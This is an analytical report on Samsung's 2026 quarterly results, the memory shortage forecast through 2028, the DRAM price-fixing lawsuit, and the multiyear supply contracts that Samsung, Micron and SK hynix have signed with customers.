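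The pay agreement may also explain why Samsung's memory business was less profitable than Micron's. Morningstar's *Samsung Electronics*, written after the July estimates, put Samsung's memory margin at 71% and Micron's at 80%, and attributed the gap to the agreement rather than to a weaker mix of products. The arithmetic supports this, since without a bonus expense of 10 trillion won, the chip division's margin would have been about 78%, even with the foundry business included.

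### Losses on phones and televisions

High memory prices had already reduced the profit of Samsung's mobile and network businesses. In the second quarter, these businesses lost 0.7 trillion won, after earning 2.8 trillion in the first. This was the mobile division's first loss, according to Shaik's *Samsung’s profit rises by over 1,800% compared to last year* (2026). The device division as a whole made its first loss since Samsung formed it, according to 이데일리's *‘89조 흑자’ vs ‘첫 적자’…삼성맨 성과급 격차 더 커진다* (2026).

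The network business improved its earnings, so the deterioration was in phones. Weak sales were not the cause, since Samsung sold more phones than in the first quarter and mobile revenue was higher than a year earlier, helped by the expensive Galaxy S26 and the cheaper A series. Daniel Araujo, who heads strategic marketing for the mobile business, blamed the price of mobile memory and expected the pressure to last through the second half of the year.

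Even a modest amount of memory can wipe out the profit on a phone. Suppose a phone sells for 400,000 won, contains 30,000 won of memory and earns 40,000 won. If the price of memory triples, the phone costs 60,000 won more to make and loses 20,000. To earn as much as before, Samsung would have to raise the price by 15%, and some buyers would then keep their old phones. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

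Higher memory costs affect expensive phones less because memory is usually a smaller part of their price. Araujo said the phone market had shrunk mainly at the cheap end. Samsung planned to sell more of its top models and foldable phones, and to persuade A-series buyers to choose a more expensive version. It also hoped to take market share while rivals struggled to get parts.

The shortage affects Samsung's phone business even though the company makes its own memory, because its chip division could sell the same chips to other buyers at the market price. Using them in a Galaxy phone means giving up that revenue, whatever the phone division pays. A higher price between the two divisions moves profit from phones to chips and leaves the group's total unchanged. So to the extent that Samsung's phones contain its own memory, part of the mobile division's loss appears in the chip division's record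 profit.

Televisions did better than phones. The football World Cup helped Samsung increase television sales and profit from a year earlier, although the higher cost of memory and other materials made televisions less profitable than in the first quarter. Appliances sold well during the air-conditioner season, but higher costs hurt them too. Shaik puts the combined loss on televisions and appliances at about 0.01 trillion won. Samsung's display business was still profitable, but Park warned that it might sell fewer screens in the second half of the year because expensive memory was raising device prices.

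These losses were small for the group. The mobile and network businesses earned 3.5 trillion won less than in the first quarter, while the chip division earned 35.5 trillion won more. Employees felt the difference more. Chip staff expected record bonuses, 이데일리 reported, while the device division lost money that quarter. Samsung was planning to reorganize the device division, according to Nam.

### Why the shares rose and closed lower

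Samsung's share price rose as much as 8.4% on 30 July but ended the day down 0.7%, Deccan Chronicle reported. Analysts had forecast an operating profit of 88.13 trillion won and revenue of 172.65 trillion, according to Quartz (2026), so profit was slightly higher than expected and revenue slightly lower. Kyal (2026) instead used forecasts from the data firm Visible Alpha and found revenue 1% above expectations.

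The call seems to have been a bigger reason for the early rise. 박 and 권 (2026) report in *삼성전자, 역대 최대 실적보다 빛난 '달라진 IR'…시장도 호응* that Samsung used to describe only the general direction of its business, but this time gave numbers and dates. Executives discussed HBM4 sales, foundry orders and long-term contracts, and forecast a memory shortage through 2028. Park said the board was discussing a special dividend and would share its plans soon. An unnamed person in the investment industry told 박 and 권 that the call differed noticeably from SK hynix's the day before.

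Samsung's policy for 2024 to 2026 is to return half of its free cash flow, the cash left after investment, to shareholders. Kyal puts free cash flow for the quarter at 91.0 trillion won, 66% more than analysts had expected. Park cautioned that advance payments from memory customers and purchases of shares for staff bonuses could affect the calculation.

Samsung's shares were up about 3% around midday, when 박 and 권 were writing, but lost that gain by the close. The KOSPI, South Korea's main share index, had fallen more than 10% at some point on each of the two previous days. Park (2026) reports in *KOSPI ‘Closes Lower Again’… Fails to Reclaim ‘6,000-point’ and ‘700-point’ Levels* that the index rose about 5% early on 30 July but closed 1.23% lower, and also points to a sharp fall in New York overnight. Samsung therefore did slightly better than the index, and much better than SK hynix, which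 lost 5.6%.

Analysts mostly attributed the weakness to doubts about the future. Kim Seok-hwan of Mirae Asset Securities said that "the chip narrative has weakened" and that investors were asking how long record margins could last, according to Deccan Chronicle. Son In-joon of Eugene Securities also thought that investors were looking beyond short-term earnings, according to the Associated Press story *Samsung posts record $62 billion profit* (Kim, 2026). Investors were worried about chipmakers' enormous spending on new capacity and about competition from China. A margin of 70% could add to these worries, since high profits had led to overbuilding before.

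Samsung's shares had already fallen 9.6% after the preliminary results of 7 July, according to Morningstar, which thought slower price increases had worried investors. AsiaOne's *Samsung flags 19-fold jump in profit, but shares slump on jitters* (2026) reported that the fall removed more than $80 billion from the company's market value.

After the full results, Morningstar lowered its estimate of a Samsung share's value by 6%, to 310,000 won. It now expected memory prices to peak lower because device makers were struggling to pass on their costs, citing the loss in Samsung's own device division. But it considered the recent fall in the shares excessive, arguing that investors who had bought with borrowed money were selling to reduce their debts and making the fall steeper. The new estimate was still about 50% above the 30 July closing price of roughly 207,000 won.

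Other analysts raised their forecasts of Samsung's 2026 revenue by 2% after the results and those of its HBM revenue by 22.8%, according to Kyal. They raised their forecasts of its capital spending by only 0.9%. Samsung spent 16.8 trillion won on buildings and equipment in the second quarter, including 15.4 trillion for the chip division. The total was 5.5 trillion won more than in the first quarter.

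Investors reacted even more negatively to SK hynix's record results on 29 July. Its profit was lower than analysts had hoped, and its shares fell more than 9% that day, according to the Associated Press story. The story gives SK hynix's quarterly revenue as 60.5 trillion won. That looks low, since TrendForce's market figures imply roughly 55 trillion won from DRAM alone, which would leave very little for NAND.

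On the morning of 31 July, Samsung's shares rose more than 20%, to 250,000 won. Kim (2026), in *250,000 Electronics and 1.62 Million INICS Corporation Recover*, attributed the rebound to the size of the earlier falls and an overnight jump in American chip shares. Kyal linked Samsung's later gains to strong results from Amazon and Microsoft, which reassured investors that spending on AI infrastructure would continue. Samsung's results had not changed since the day before, so the small fall in its shares on 30 July is weak evidence of what investors thought of the results.

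## Samsung's forecast of a shortage through 2028 and its reasons

Investors doubted how long such profits could last, and the first analyst to speak on the call, Dongwon Kim of KB Securities, asked whether the memory shortage would continue into 2027 and what Samsung expected from demand in the longer term. Jaejune Kim, the head of memory sales, replied that the shortage would be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and would last through 2028. Samsung had compared only 2026 and 2027 in April, so the forecast for 2028 was new.

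Press coverage in early August presented Kim's earlier answer as a new warning. *Samsung warns RAM-pocalypse could last until 2028* (Amir, 2026) appeared on TechRadar on 3 August, but Kim had given the answer the Thursday before.

### "Through", "into" and "until" 2028

Samsung took analysts' questions in Korean, so every English version of the answer is a translation, and the versions differ. In the transcript of the call, Samsung expects the shortage to "persist through 2028". Cho and Choi (2026), in *SamsungElectronics*, also write "through 2028". The Asia Business Daily's *[Conference Call] Samsung Electronics* uses "through" in the headline but "into 2028 as well" in the text, and The Investor uses "into 2028". The News International's *Samsung sees chip shortage lasting until 2028* (2026) quotes Kim as saying that the shortage would continue "in 2028", which doesn't match its headline.

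These versions can differ by a year. A shortage that lasts "until 2028" could end as early as January 1, 2028. One that lasts "into 2028" continues for some part of the year and could end that spring, while one that lasts "through 2028" covers the whole year. A company that postponed a large server purchase to the summer of 2028 could therefore avoid a shortage lasting "until 2028", but not one lasting "through 2028".

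Some of the confusion may come from the Korean particle *kkaji*, which can mean "until" or "through" and normally includes the period named. Kim's next remark also supports "through". He said the market "beyond 2029" was hard to judge because visibility was more limited, which suggests he thought he could see to the end of 2028. He gave no date for the end of the shortage. The forecast stops at the end of 2028 because Samsung could not see further, but a headline with "until 2028" makes that year look like the predicted end.

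The translations also differ on when supply could increase. In the transcript, Kim thought a significant increase in incremental supply was unlikely "through 2028". The Asia Business Daily has "before 2028", which would allow for an increase during 2028, and Cho and Choi have "by 2028", which could mean either.

The sources also differ slightly on how long a new fab takes from the start of construction to wafer production. The transcript gives more than three years, while The Asia Business Daily and The Investor both give more than three and a half. The interpreter probably left out the half, since two Korean outlets have the longer figure. A fab begun in July 2026 would produce its first wafers after July 2029 on the shorter estimate and after January 2030 on the longer one, too late to add supply in 2028.

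To produce wafers by the end of 2028, a fab that takes three years to build must have been started by the end of 2025, and one that takes three and a half years by the middle of 2025. The two versions differ only on whether fabs started in the second half of 2025 could meet that date. DRAM prices didn't rise sharply until the last quarter of that year, so producers had little reason to rush to build before then.

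Samsung's foundry plans are consistent with a long lead time. The company intended to start building a second fab in Taylor, Texas, by the end of 2026 and to reach mass production by 2030.

### From AI agents to a shortage of memory

Kim's first reason was the spread of AI agents, which he said has made the number of tokens that models process grow exponentially, raising demand for ordinary servers as well as AI servers. Model developers can't rent enough capacity from the largest cloud companies, so they turn to smaller providers that specialize in AI, called neoclouds. The neoclouds buy from server makers, which then ask Samsung for more memory. Because scarce memory limits how fast both kinds of cloud company can grow, some developers have started approaching Samsung directly with long-term forecasts and requests for multiyear contracts.

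These customers' unmet demand from 2026 will carry over into 2027, on top of their new needs. Producers are investing more, but a fab started now will not add to supply before 2029. Kim concluded that the gap would widen in 2027 and last through 2028.

Demand for memory is less closely tied to the number of tokens than this suggests, because the number of servers a cloud company needs also depends on how many tokens each server can process. If the number of tokens triples while better chips and software let each server process twice as many, the company needs only one and a half times as many servers. Kim gave no growth rate for tokens or for the memory they require.

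Customers were still asking for more memory after prices had roughly quadrupled in a year, which is better evidence of strong demand. Kim acknowledged that demand from phone and PC makers was weakening as they raised their own prices, but said that growth in demand for server DRAM, SSDs and HBM exceeded this decline.

### Counting the same server twice

Kim's account of who was asking for memory also shows how Samsung could overestimate demand. Suppose a developer needs servers containing 20 petabytes of DRAM. It asks both a large cloud company and a neocloud for that capacity, and also asks Samsung to be safe. The cloud company, the neocloud's server maker and the developer then each ask Samsung for 20 petabytes, so Samsung has requests for 60 petabytes when the developer needs only 20. If all three also ask SK hynix and Micron for the same amount, requests across the industry total 180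 petabytes.

Nobody in this example has exaggerated, unlike a buyer that orders extra because it expects to receive only half. But the other requests may disappear once the developer has its servers.

Not all of the overlap would disappear, because while AI capacity is scarce, a cloud company that loses one customer can probably rent the servers to another. Samsung was also trying to screen out weak requests. Kim said it gave priority to customers who could guarantee their future demand, and the multiyear contracts require large advance payments, which make it expensive to order the same memory twice. Requests without contracts are more doubtful, and presumably made up many of the "incoming requests" on which Kim based his prediction about 2027.

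The prediction also depends heavily on unmet demand carrying over from one year to the next. Suppose customers want 120 units of memory in 2026 and producers make 100, leaving a gap of 20. In 2027, producers make 115 and new demand is 130. The gap shrinks to 15 if no demand carries over from 2026, but grows to 35 if all 20 units do.

How much unmet demand carries over to the next year depends on the buyer. A cloud company that postpones a data center for lack of memory still needs that memory the next year. A phone maker that builds fewer phones in 2026 won't necessarily make up for it in 2027, since many people keep their current phones longer and some may lose interest in upgrading. Adding the 2026 backlog to customers' requests for 2027 could also count some demand twice, because those requests may already include what the customers failed to get in 2026.

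### What existing fabs can add

The time needed to build a fab is the strongest part of the argument, but it limits only the output of new fabs, and supply was still growing. Samsung expected to ship a mid-single-digit percentage more bits of DRAM in the third quarter than in the second, and a high-single-digit percentage more NAND. Because stocks were so low, most of this growth had to come from production. If shipments grew 5% a quarter for DRAM and 8% for NAND, they would be about 22% and 36% higher after a year, though Samsung gave no forecast that far ahead and growth varies from quarter to quarter.

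Kim therefore cannot have meant that output would stay flat through 2028. The phrase "incremental supply" in the transcript suggests the more modest claim that the amount added each year would not increase much. The newspaper versions leave out "incremental", which makes the claim sound more absolute.

Samsung was expanding its newer DRAM process and improving yields, and it planned to begin mass production of V10, its next generation of NAND, in August. Moving wafers to HBM can offset much of the gain from the DRAM improvements. Suppose a producer uses 80 wafers for conventional DRAM and 20 for HBM, which needs 3.5 times as much wafer area per bit. If a new process puts 20% more bits on every wafer and the producer moves another 10 wafers to HBM, its total bit output rises by 10% instead of 20%.

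| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional DRAM | 80 | 84 | +5% |
| HBM | 5.7 | 10.3 | +80% |
| All DRAM | 85.7 | 94.3 | +10% |

Buyers of PC, phone and server memory would get only 5% more, although the fab had become 20% more productive. (The numbers are an illustration and don't describe Samsung's lines.)

Producers can also add machines to existing fabs with spare cleanroom space, but Samsung did not tell analysts how much of that space it had. That makes it hard to estimate how much more it could produce before 2029.

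Limited supply causes a shortage only while demand stays high. If cloud companies cut their spending in 2027, the shortage could end without any new fabs.

### Could producers be holding supply back?

Samsung's DRAM shipments may have grown only modestly because its fabs were full, or because the company preferred high prices to higher output. A large producer can have a reason to limit output even without coordinating with rivals, because selling additional chips lowers the price of its other chips.

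Suppose that every 1% added to the world's DRAM supply lowers the price by 3%. Samsung has about 38% of the market, so to add 1% to world supply it would have to raise its own output by about 2.6%. Its revenue would then be 1.026 × 0.97, or slightly less than before, and it would have more chips to pay for. A producer with 5% of the market would have to raise its output by 20% to have the same effect on the price, and its revenue would grow by 16%. Small producers therefore have more reason to expand. (The 3% is an assumption. If prices were less sensitive to supply, Samsung would gain from expanding too.)

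US antitrust law allows competitors to make similar decisions independently, even if each is watching what the others do. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids competitors to agree with each other on those decisions.

On 25 June 2026, American buyers sued Samsung, SK hynix and Micron in federal court in the Northern District of California, alleging such an agreement. The 17 plaintiffs in *Garciaguirre v. Samsung Electronics* are 14 individuals and three small PC businesses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron sued over alleged DRAM price fixing*. They are indirect purchasers, who bought memory or devices containing it through other sellers. They want the court to let them represent other buyers, order the companies to stop restricting supply and award three times their damages.

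The plaintiffs allege that the companies cut production from late 2022 and then used the move to HBM as cover for making less conventional DRAM. They also point to decisions in spring 2025 to stop making DDR4 and to Micron's decision that December to close Crucial, its consumer memory brand. Financial News' *Samsung Electronics and SK hynix drove up iPad prices* (2026) reports that they cite Apple's price increases for iPads and Macs as an example of the harm. The plaintiffs put the rise in DRAM prices at about 700%, over four years according to Tom's Hardware but over 18 months according to LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026).

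### Earlier price-fixing cases

DRAM makers ran a cartel between 1998 and 2002, fixing the prices they charged PC companies such as Dell, HP and Apple. Some executives went to prison. Samsung paid a criminal fine of $300 million in 2005, then the second-largest antitrust penalty in US history, and Hynix, now SK hynix, paid $185 million, according to TrendForce. Two other makers, Infineon and Elpida, paid $160 million and $84 million.

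Micron cooperated with prosecutors in return for amnesty, so TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring* (2026) wrongly reports that it pleaded guilty. Amnesty did not protect it from civil claims. In July 2006, Delaware and 33 other states sued Micron and six other manufacturers, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Attorney General Carl C. Danberg Announces Lawsuit Against DRAM Manufacturers* (2006). Samsung and the Taiwanese maker Winbond settled for $113 million in 2007, and the remaining defendants later settled for $173 million, according to NAAG's *California v. Infineon Technologies* (2020).

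In a later case, closer to the current one, buyers sued the same three companies in 2018, accusing them of restricting supply from 2016 to 2018. The district court dismissed the suit in 2020, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal in 2022. The appeals judges thought lawful behavior in a free market was the more likely explanation. Companies that had bought DRAM directly from the makers then dropped their own appeal, according to *Making History*, an account by O'Melveny, the law firm that represented Samsung.

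### The ruling of November 2026

In early September, the three companies relied on that precedent when they asked the court to dismiss the new suit. They argued that the plaintiffs were recycling claims the Ninth Circuit had already rejected, according to MLex's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron move to dismiss US DRAM price-fixing claims* (2026). They also said the boom in demand for AI was an obvious explanation for their conduct.

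On 14 November, Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss the case. At this stage a judge must treat the plaintiffs' factual claims as true and decide only whether they make an illegal agreement plausible. Similar conduct by competitors isn't enough, so the plaintiffs must also allege "plus factors", facts that point to an agreement behind the conduct. LitNews gives the fullest account of how Wise treated each allegation.

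| Allegation | Judge Wise's view |
|---|---|
| Production cuts in 2022 and 2023 | Similar conduct, although Samsung cut about four and a half months after the others |
| Shift to HBM | Similar conduct, but insufficient alone because HBM was more profitable when the shift began |
| Long-term contracts for HBM but not conventional DRAM, closure of Crucial, no expansion despite record prices | Suggests an agreement |
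| Delays to new DRAM fabs at Samsung and Micron | Suggests an agreement |
| Decisions by all three to leave DDR4 within one quarter | Suggests an agreement |
| Retreat from DDR3 | Does not count, because Micron kept making it |
| Near-identical questions to customers from January 2026 | Strongly suggests an agreement |
| Public statements to investors | Do not help the plaintiffs |
| Meetings at industry conferences | Given no weight |

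According to TechSpot, all three companies began asking buyers at almost the same time how they planned to use the DRAM they were ordering. The answers could help a cartel control who gets memory, but they could also help a producer acting alone find out whether two buyers wanted memory for the same server.

Wise did not accept the AI boom as an explanation for the questions, because the boom had begun years before January 2026. But producers did not run out of DRAM stocks until late 2025, so one would expect them to start deciding whose orders were real around January 2026. That would explain the timing, but it is harder to see why three competitors would independently write nearly the same questions.

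Other allegations have ordinary explanations too. The production cuts of 2022 and 2023 came during a glut in which Samsung lost trillions of won on chips. The plaintiffs allege that Samsung and SK hynix refused long-term contracts for conventional DRAM, but by July 2026 Samsung had signed multiyear agreements with five large data center customers. These agreements suggest that any such policy had changed, though they don't disprove an earlier refusal and do little for PC makers.

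Wise compared the delayed fabs to oil refineries, whose capacity is difficult to change quickly. A company that decides not to build therefore risks losing customers to its rivals for years, unless it knows that they won't build either. But the same difficulty makes building hard to reverse, as memory makers had seen in the last glut, so they could be cautious without any agreement.

The ruling makes the suit more serious than its 2018 predecessor, but the court has not found that the companies conspired. Tom's Hardware's *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit* and Caixin's *存储三巨头三星、SK海力士、美光遭反垄断诉讼 美法院驳回撤诉申请* (2026) also reported the decision. The companies had until 7 December to file formal answers, and the first case management conference was set for 12 January 2027. If the case continues, the plaintiffs will be able to demand internal documents, which could reveal far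 more about any agreement than prices or production figures.

### Cleanrooms first, machines later

Samsung builds cleanroom space early and adds machines later, a policy Kim called "disciplined supply management" on the July call. The policy is consistent with both explanations. Building early is a real commitment because the space costs money even when empty, but Samsung can also leave it empty if it thinks more output would lower prices.

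Samsung's capital spending rose by almost half in the second quarter, from 11.3 trillion won to 16.8 trillion. The chip division spent 15.4 trillion of that, but only part went to memory, because the division also includes the foundry business, which was spending more on its plant in Taylor, Texas. Samsung attributed the increase in memory investment to a new fab in Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul, and other infrastructure.

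Kyal gives a lower total of 14.1 trillion won without explaining the difference. The reason is probably timing, since Kyal lists the figure beside free cash flow, which analysts calculate from cash already paid, while Samsung's 16.8 trillion may include buildings and machines it had not yet paid for. Kyal also reports that the 14.1 trillion was 31.5% below analysts' expectations, which implies a forecast of about 20.6 trillion, well above even Samsung's own figure.

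Samsung had the money to invest more. It held 167.6 trillion won in net cash at the end of June, according to Cho and Choi, and the chip division's operating profit was almost six times its capital spending. A shortage of equipment, builders or finished cleanroom space, or fear of another glut, could have held spending back.

The increase in spending is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep output low indefinitely. It is much weaker evidence about the present shortage, because money spent on a new building in 2026 adds no chips that year. It also doesn't settle the plaintiffs' claims about 2022 to 2025. Determining whether Samsung was holding back output would require knowing how much finished cleanroom stood empty while prices were at a record, and how soon the company could have got machines to fill it. Total capital spending doesn't show either, because it combines buildings with machines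 and memory with foundry.

### What Samsung gains if customers believe it

Samsung also benefits if its customers expect a long shortage. A buyer who thinks memory will be scarce for two more years has good reason to sign a long contract, pay part of the cost in advance and accept a minimum price. Buyers may also order early or build up stocks, which makes the shortage worse in the meantime. Samsung was addressing investors as well, and Ryu Young-ho, an analyst at NH Investment & Securities, described the call as "one of the more reassuring" in some time, according to The News International.

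This is a reason to look for evidence beyond Samsung's own statements, but it doesn't make the forecast wrong. Samsung sees orders that outsiders don't. Exaggerating would also be risky for the company, because a forecast of years of high prices encourages rivals to build fabs and could lead customers to redesign their products to use less memory.

Samsung's contracts suggest that it was less certain about the years after 2028. Kim said that multiyear agreements would help Samsung hedge its "mid- to long-term risk", and that price floors would protect its investments if market prices fell. Samsung would have little need for a floor if it were sure prices would stay high for all five years.

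## The five-year supply contracts

How well a floor protects Samsung depends on the contract's other terms. On the July call, Jaejune Kim gave the first detailed description of the agreements that Samsung had announced in April. Each runs for five years, and the two sides can agree once a year to extend it by another year. If they extend it every year, the customer always has about five years of supply under contract, but if they stop, the contract ends when its remaining years are up.

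Customers must also make large advance payments. Samsung had received about a quarter of the agreed total by the end of July, but did not disclose the amount because of confidentiality terms. For mainstream products, the contracts set a price floor, the minimum the customer must pay even if the market price falls lower. Samsung varies its pricing by type of customer and product.

Samsung had signed five-year contracts with its "top 5 global data center customers" and was in the final stage of talks with five more. It did not name any of them. TechSpot described the first group as the world's five largest data center operators, though Kim may have meant the five that buy the most from Samsung. 董 went further in *三星电话会*, writing that Samsung had signed with the world's ten largest technology companies.

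By the October call, Samsung had ten large customers under contract and was negotiating with another ten, according to 권 (2026) in *삼성전자 "메모리 장기공급계약 10곳 완료…추가 10곳 협상 중*. Some of those talks were nearly finished. 김 (2026) reported in *삼성 “메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상* that the first contracts had gone to companies building AI services, but phone, car electronics and network equipment companies now wanted them too. Customers who had already signed were asking for extra years and for more memory in the years already agreed, but Samsung said it had little to spare.

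### 60% to 70% of what?

Kim said Samsung had planned to commit about 60% to 70% of its total capacity to long-term contracts and keep the rest for other customers. Once it signed the five pending contracts, the committed volume would "easily" reach that range for DRAM and NAND together.

The percentage is a share of future capacity. In July Kim measured it against the company's medium- to long-term production plan, and in October Samsung specified its 2030 capacity. Suppose Samsung can make 100 units of memory in 2027 and 150 in 2030. A target of 65% then means 97.5 units in 2030. If customers had contracted for that amount every year, Samsung would have only 2.5 units left for other buyers in 2027. It would have much more left if the contracted volumes started small and grew. The target alone is therefore not enough to work out how much of Samsung's 2027 output is under contract.

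### How a price floor works

Suppose Samsung has 65% of its output under contract with a floor of 60, and the market price falls from 100 to 40. Contract customers pay 60 and everyone else pays 40:

0.65 × 60 + 0.35 × 40 = 53

With the contracts, Samsung's average price falls by 47% instead of 60%. The difference in profit is proportionally larger. If each unit costs 30 to make, profit per unit falls from 70 to 23 with the contracts and to 10 without them.

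These numbers are invented, and Samsung has not disclosed its real floors. The example assumes that every contract has the same floor and that customers take everything they agreed to buy. Since Samsung uses the floors to protect its investments, it probably based them on the cost of building and equipping fabs. The floors could be far below the record prices of 2026.

### What each side gains and risks

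The customer gets memory that it might otherwise be unable to buy at any price. A cloud company that has spent billions on processors and buildings loses more from leaving them idle than from overpaying for memory. In return, the customer takes the risk that memory will become cheap again, or that it will need less memory because its AI services sell poorly or its software uses memory more efficiently. It also ties up cash in the advance payment. At 5% interest, a $1 billion payment held for three years costs the customer about $150 million.

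Samsung gets a minimum income, cash in advance and a better idea of how much capacity to build, but it gives up some freedom to sell to the highest bidder. It also becomes more dependent on a few buyers whose fortunes are linked. Kim said Samsung avoids relying too heavily on any one customer, but ten customers give little protection if they are all buying for AI and demand for AI falls. TechSpot quotes Josh Gilbert, an analyst at the broker eToro, as saying Samsung was "more exposed than ever" to memory prices and to demand from the largest cloud companies. The phone and car companies that came forward later would spread the risk somewhat.

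Customers without a contract share the chips left over after contract orders. In a shortage, they may pay more than contract customers, and they are the first to go without.

### Contracts can slow price rises too

A customer who accepts a price floor may want a ceiling in exchange. If 65% of output has a ceiling of 110 and the market price rises from 100 to 150, the average price rises only to 124 (0.65 × 110 + 0.35 × 150). Samsung has described floors but no ceilings. Since its pricing varies by customer, some contracts may still cap the price, fix it or adjust it slowly.

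Morningstar suspected this effect in the second quarter, when Samsung's DRAM price rose 42% instead of the forecast 48%. If the market price rose 48% and contract prices didn't change, contracts covering only an eighth of sales would produce that gap. If contract prices rose half as fast as the market, contracts would have to cover a quarter of sales.

Both shares are plausible, but Samsung had only just begun to announce the contracts and did not disclose how much it delivered under them that quarter. Morningstar's forecast may simply have been too high.

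### Micron's and SK hynix's versions

Micron has disclosed much more than Samsung. By 24 June it had signed 16 "strategic customer agreements", according to Micron's *MU Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026), a transcript of its call that day. Four are with very large customers, three with medium-sized ones and nine with smaller companies in the car industry. The car agreements generally last three years and the others typically five, to the end of 2030. They are take-or-pay contracts, meaning the customer has to pay for the agreed volume even if it doesn't want the chips.

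The largest agreements have a price floor for the whole term and, for existing products, a ceiling at the market price of April to June 2026. A few have fixed prices or follow the market without limits. Micron expects its agreements to cover half or more of its revenue once it has signed all those it plans. It expects about 40% of its total revenue to have a fixed price or a ceiling near the spring 2026 level. It will negotiate higher prices for new types of memory as they appear. By 2030 customers will probably be buying many products that did not exist in 2026, so the original ceilings will apply to a shrinking share of their purchases.

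Micron's figures allow a rough estimate of the price floors in its contracts. The 16 agreements cover about 20% of its DRAM volume and a third of its NAND volume. From March to May, Micron sold $31.3 billion of DRAM and $9.9 billion of NAND, so those shares were worth about $9.6 billion. At that rate, they would bring in about $170 billion over the four and a half years to the end of 2030. At their minimum prices and volumes, 14 of the agreements would bring in about $100 billion, a little under 60% of that. If Micron ships more memory each year, as it plans to, the price floors must be even lower relative to spring prices.

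The contracts also set a minimum price. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said these floors would give the company a gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) well above its best quarter in any past cycle, which was about 61% in 2018. Production costs were about 15% of revenue in the spring of 2026. If the cost per chip stays the same, the price can fall to about 39% of its spring level before the margin drops to 61%. Micron's floors are therefore probably between 40% and 60% of its spring prices. A fall to the floor would be severe by the standards of most industries, but Micron would still be very profitable.

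SK hynix had contracts with about ten customers in July and 14 by late October. These contracts covered more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026). Prices follow the market within a range agreed with each customer, and the customer pays a deposit, according to *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청* (권, 2026). *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판* (박, 2026) reports that SK hynix intends to keep roughly the same share under contract in later years and adjust the rest of its output to the market.

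| | Samsung, October | SK hynix, October | Micron, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 10 customers | 14 customers | 16 agreements |
| Usual term | 5 years, with yearly talks on adding one | 5 years, with some extensions under discussion | To the end of 2030 |
| Share under contract | Target of 60–70% of 2030 capacity | Over 50% of 2027 and 2028 capacity | About 20% of DRAM and a third of NAND volume |
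| Price | Floors for mainstream products | Within an agreed range | Floor and ceiling in the largest agreements |
| Money in advance | Large, amount secret | Deposits, amount not disclosed | $22 billion expected, partly as bank guarantees |

The shares are hard to compare because each company measures something different. Samsung's share is a target, and Micron's had only begun to grow when Micron published the figure.

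### What a deposit adds to a promise

When the market price falls below the floor, a customer can save money by breaking the contract and buying elsewhere. The saving is the gap between the two prices multiplied by the volume it still has to buy. Suppose a customer has 100 units left to buy at a floor of 60, and the market price is 40, so buying elsewhere would save it 2,000. If the only penalty is losing its deposit, the customer is better off leaving with a deposit of 1,000 but better off staying with one of 2,500.

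Micron expected to receive $22 billion in deposits and similar commitments under its signed agreements, about $18 billion in cash and about $4 billion in letters of credit, which are bank payment guarantees. The company said it "projected" to receive the money, although Fortune (2026) wrote that it had already collected it. Fortune also reported that customers who withdraw lose their deposits. Those who stay get the cash back, mostly in the second half of the term. Until then, Micron can spend it freely, according to S&P Global (2026).

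The $22 billion in deposits is 22% of the minimum revenue of $100 billion. If the market price fell a third below the floor and stayed there, as in the example above, customers who left at the start could save about $33 billion and would lose the $22 billion. The deposits alone would not be enough to keep them in the contracts. Micron could also sue for the unpaid purchases, since S&P Global describes the $100 billion as contractually enforceable, and a customer who broke its contract could expect low priority in the next shortage.

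Morningstar doubted that Samsung's customers had much at stake. It saw no material contribution from the advance payments in Samsung's balance sheet and concluded that they were still small. It argued that without large deposits, the biggest cloud companies would be willing to abandon their commitments if AI earned less than they hoped. Its conclusion about the payments may have been premature, because Samsung was still waiting for three-quarters of the money, and some of what it had received by the July call may have arrived after the balance sheet date of 30 June. But the conclusion is difficult to refute because the amount has not been disclosed.

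### How earlier long contracts fared

Multiyear terms and advance payments are not new to the memory industry. In November 2005 Apple agreed to buy NAND flash memory from Samsung, Hynix, Micron, Intel and Toshiba through 2010, and to pay $1.25 billion in advance. NAND prices still fell steeply over the next few years, but Apple was only one buyer, so its contracts could hardly have stabilized the whole market.

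A long-term contract for polysilicon, the raw material for solar cells and chip wafers, faced a more severe test. While polysilicon was scarce in the 2000s, the German solar company SolarWorld signed long take-or-pay contracts with the American producer Hemlock. The market price later fell to a fraction of the contract price, and SolarWorld stopped buying. In 2016 a US federal court ordered a SolarWorld subsidiary to pay Hemlock almost $800 million. The parent company filed for insolvency the following year. Hemlock's contract was enforceable, but its customer could not afford the promised price.

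Large cloud companies are much richer than SolarWorld was, so they are less likely to run out of money and default. The terms also seem stricter than in earlier memory contracts. In its *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026), Micron called its new agreements "different from prior LTAs" (long-term agreements) because they contain specific commitments over several years.

However, a memory maker may be reluctant to sue a company that buys a large part of its output and will choose suppliers for the next generation of servers. The two sides are more likely to renegotiate. In Samsung's yearly talks, a customer could offer to add a year in return for a lower floor. Samsung would keep the customer and the volume but lose some of the floor's protection.

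### Could the contracts end the memory cycle?

The producers think the contracts will permanently change their business. Kim said Samsung would become less exposed to the cycle, which he blamed on swings in demand for consumer products. In Micron (2026), Mehrotra predicted the agreements would make the company's results considerably more durable and predictable. SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, spoke of a structural change in the industry, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*.

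Memory makers have often built too much because they had to guess future demand, and a producer with binding orders for several years has less to guess. It can construct a building early and buy machines only as customers commit. Samsung already works this way, and SK hynix plans to start building its new fabs earlier but open their cleanrooms in stages, 권 and 박 reported. Customers with take-or-pay contracts would also keep paying for memory in a downturn, when previously they would have stopped.

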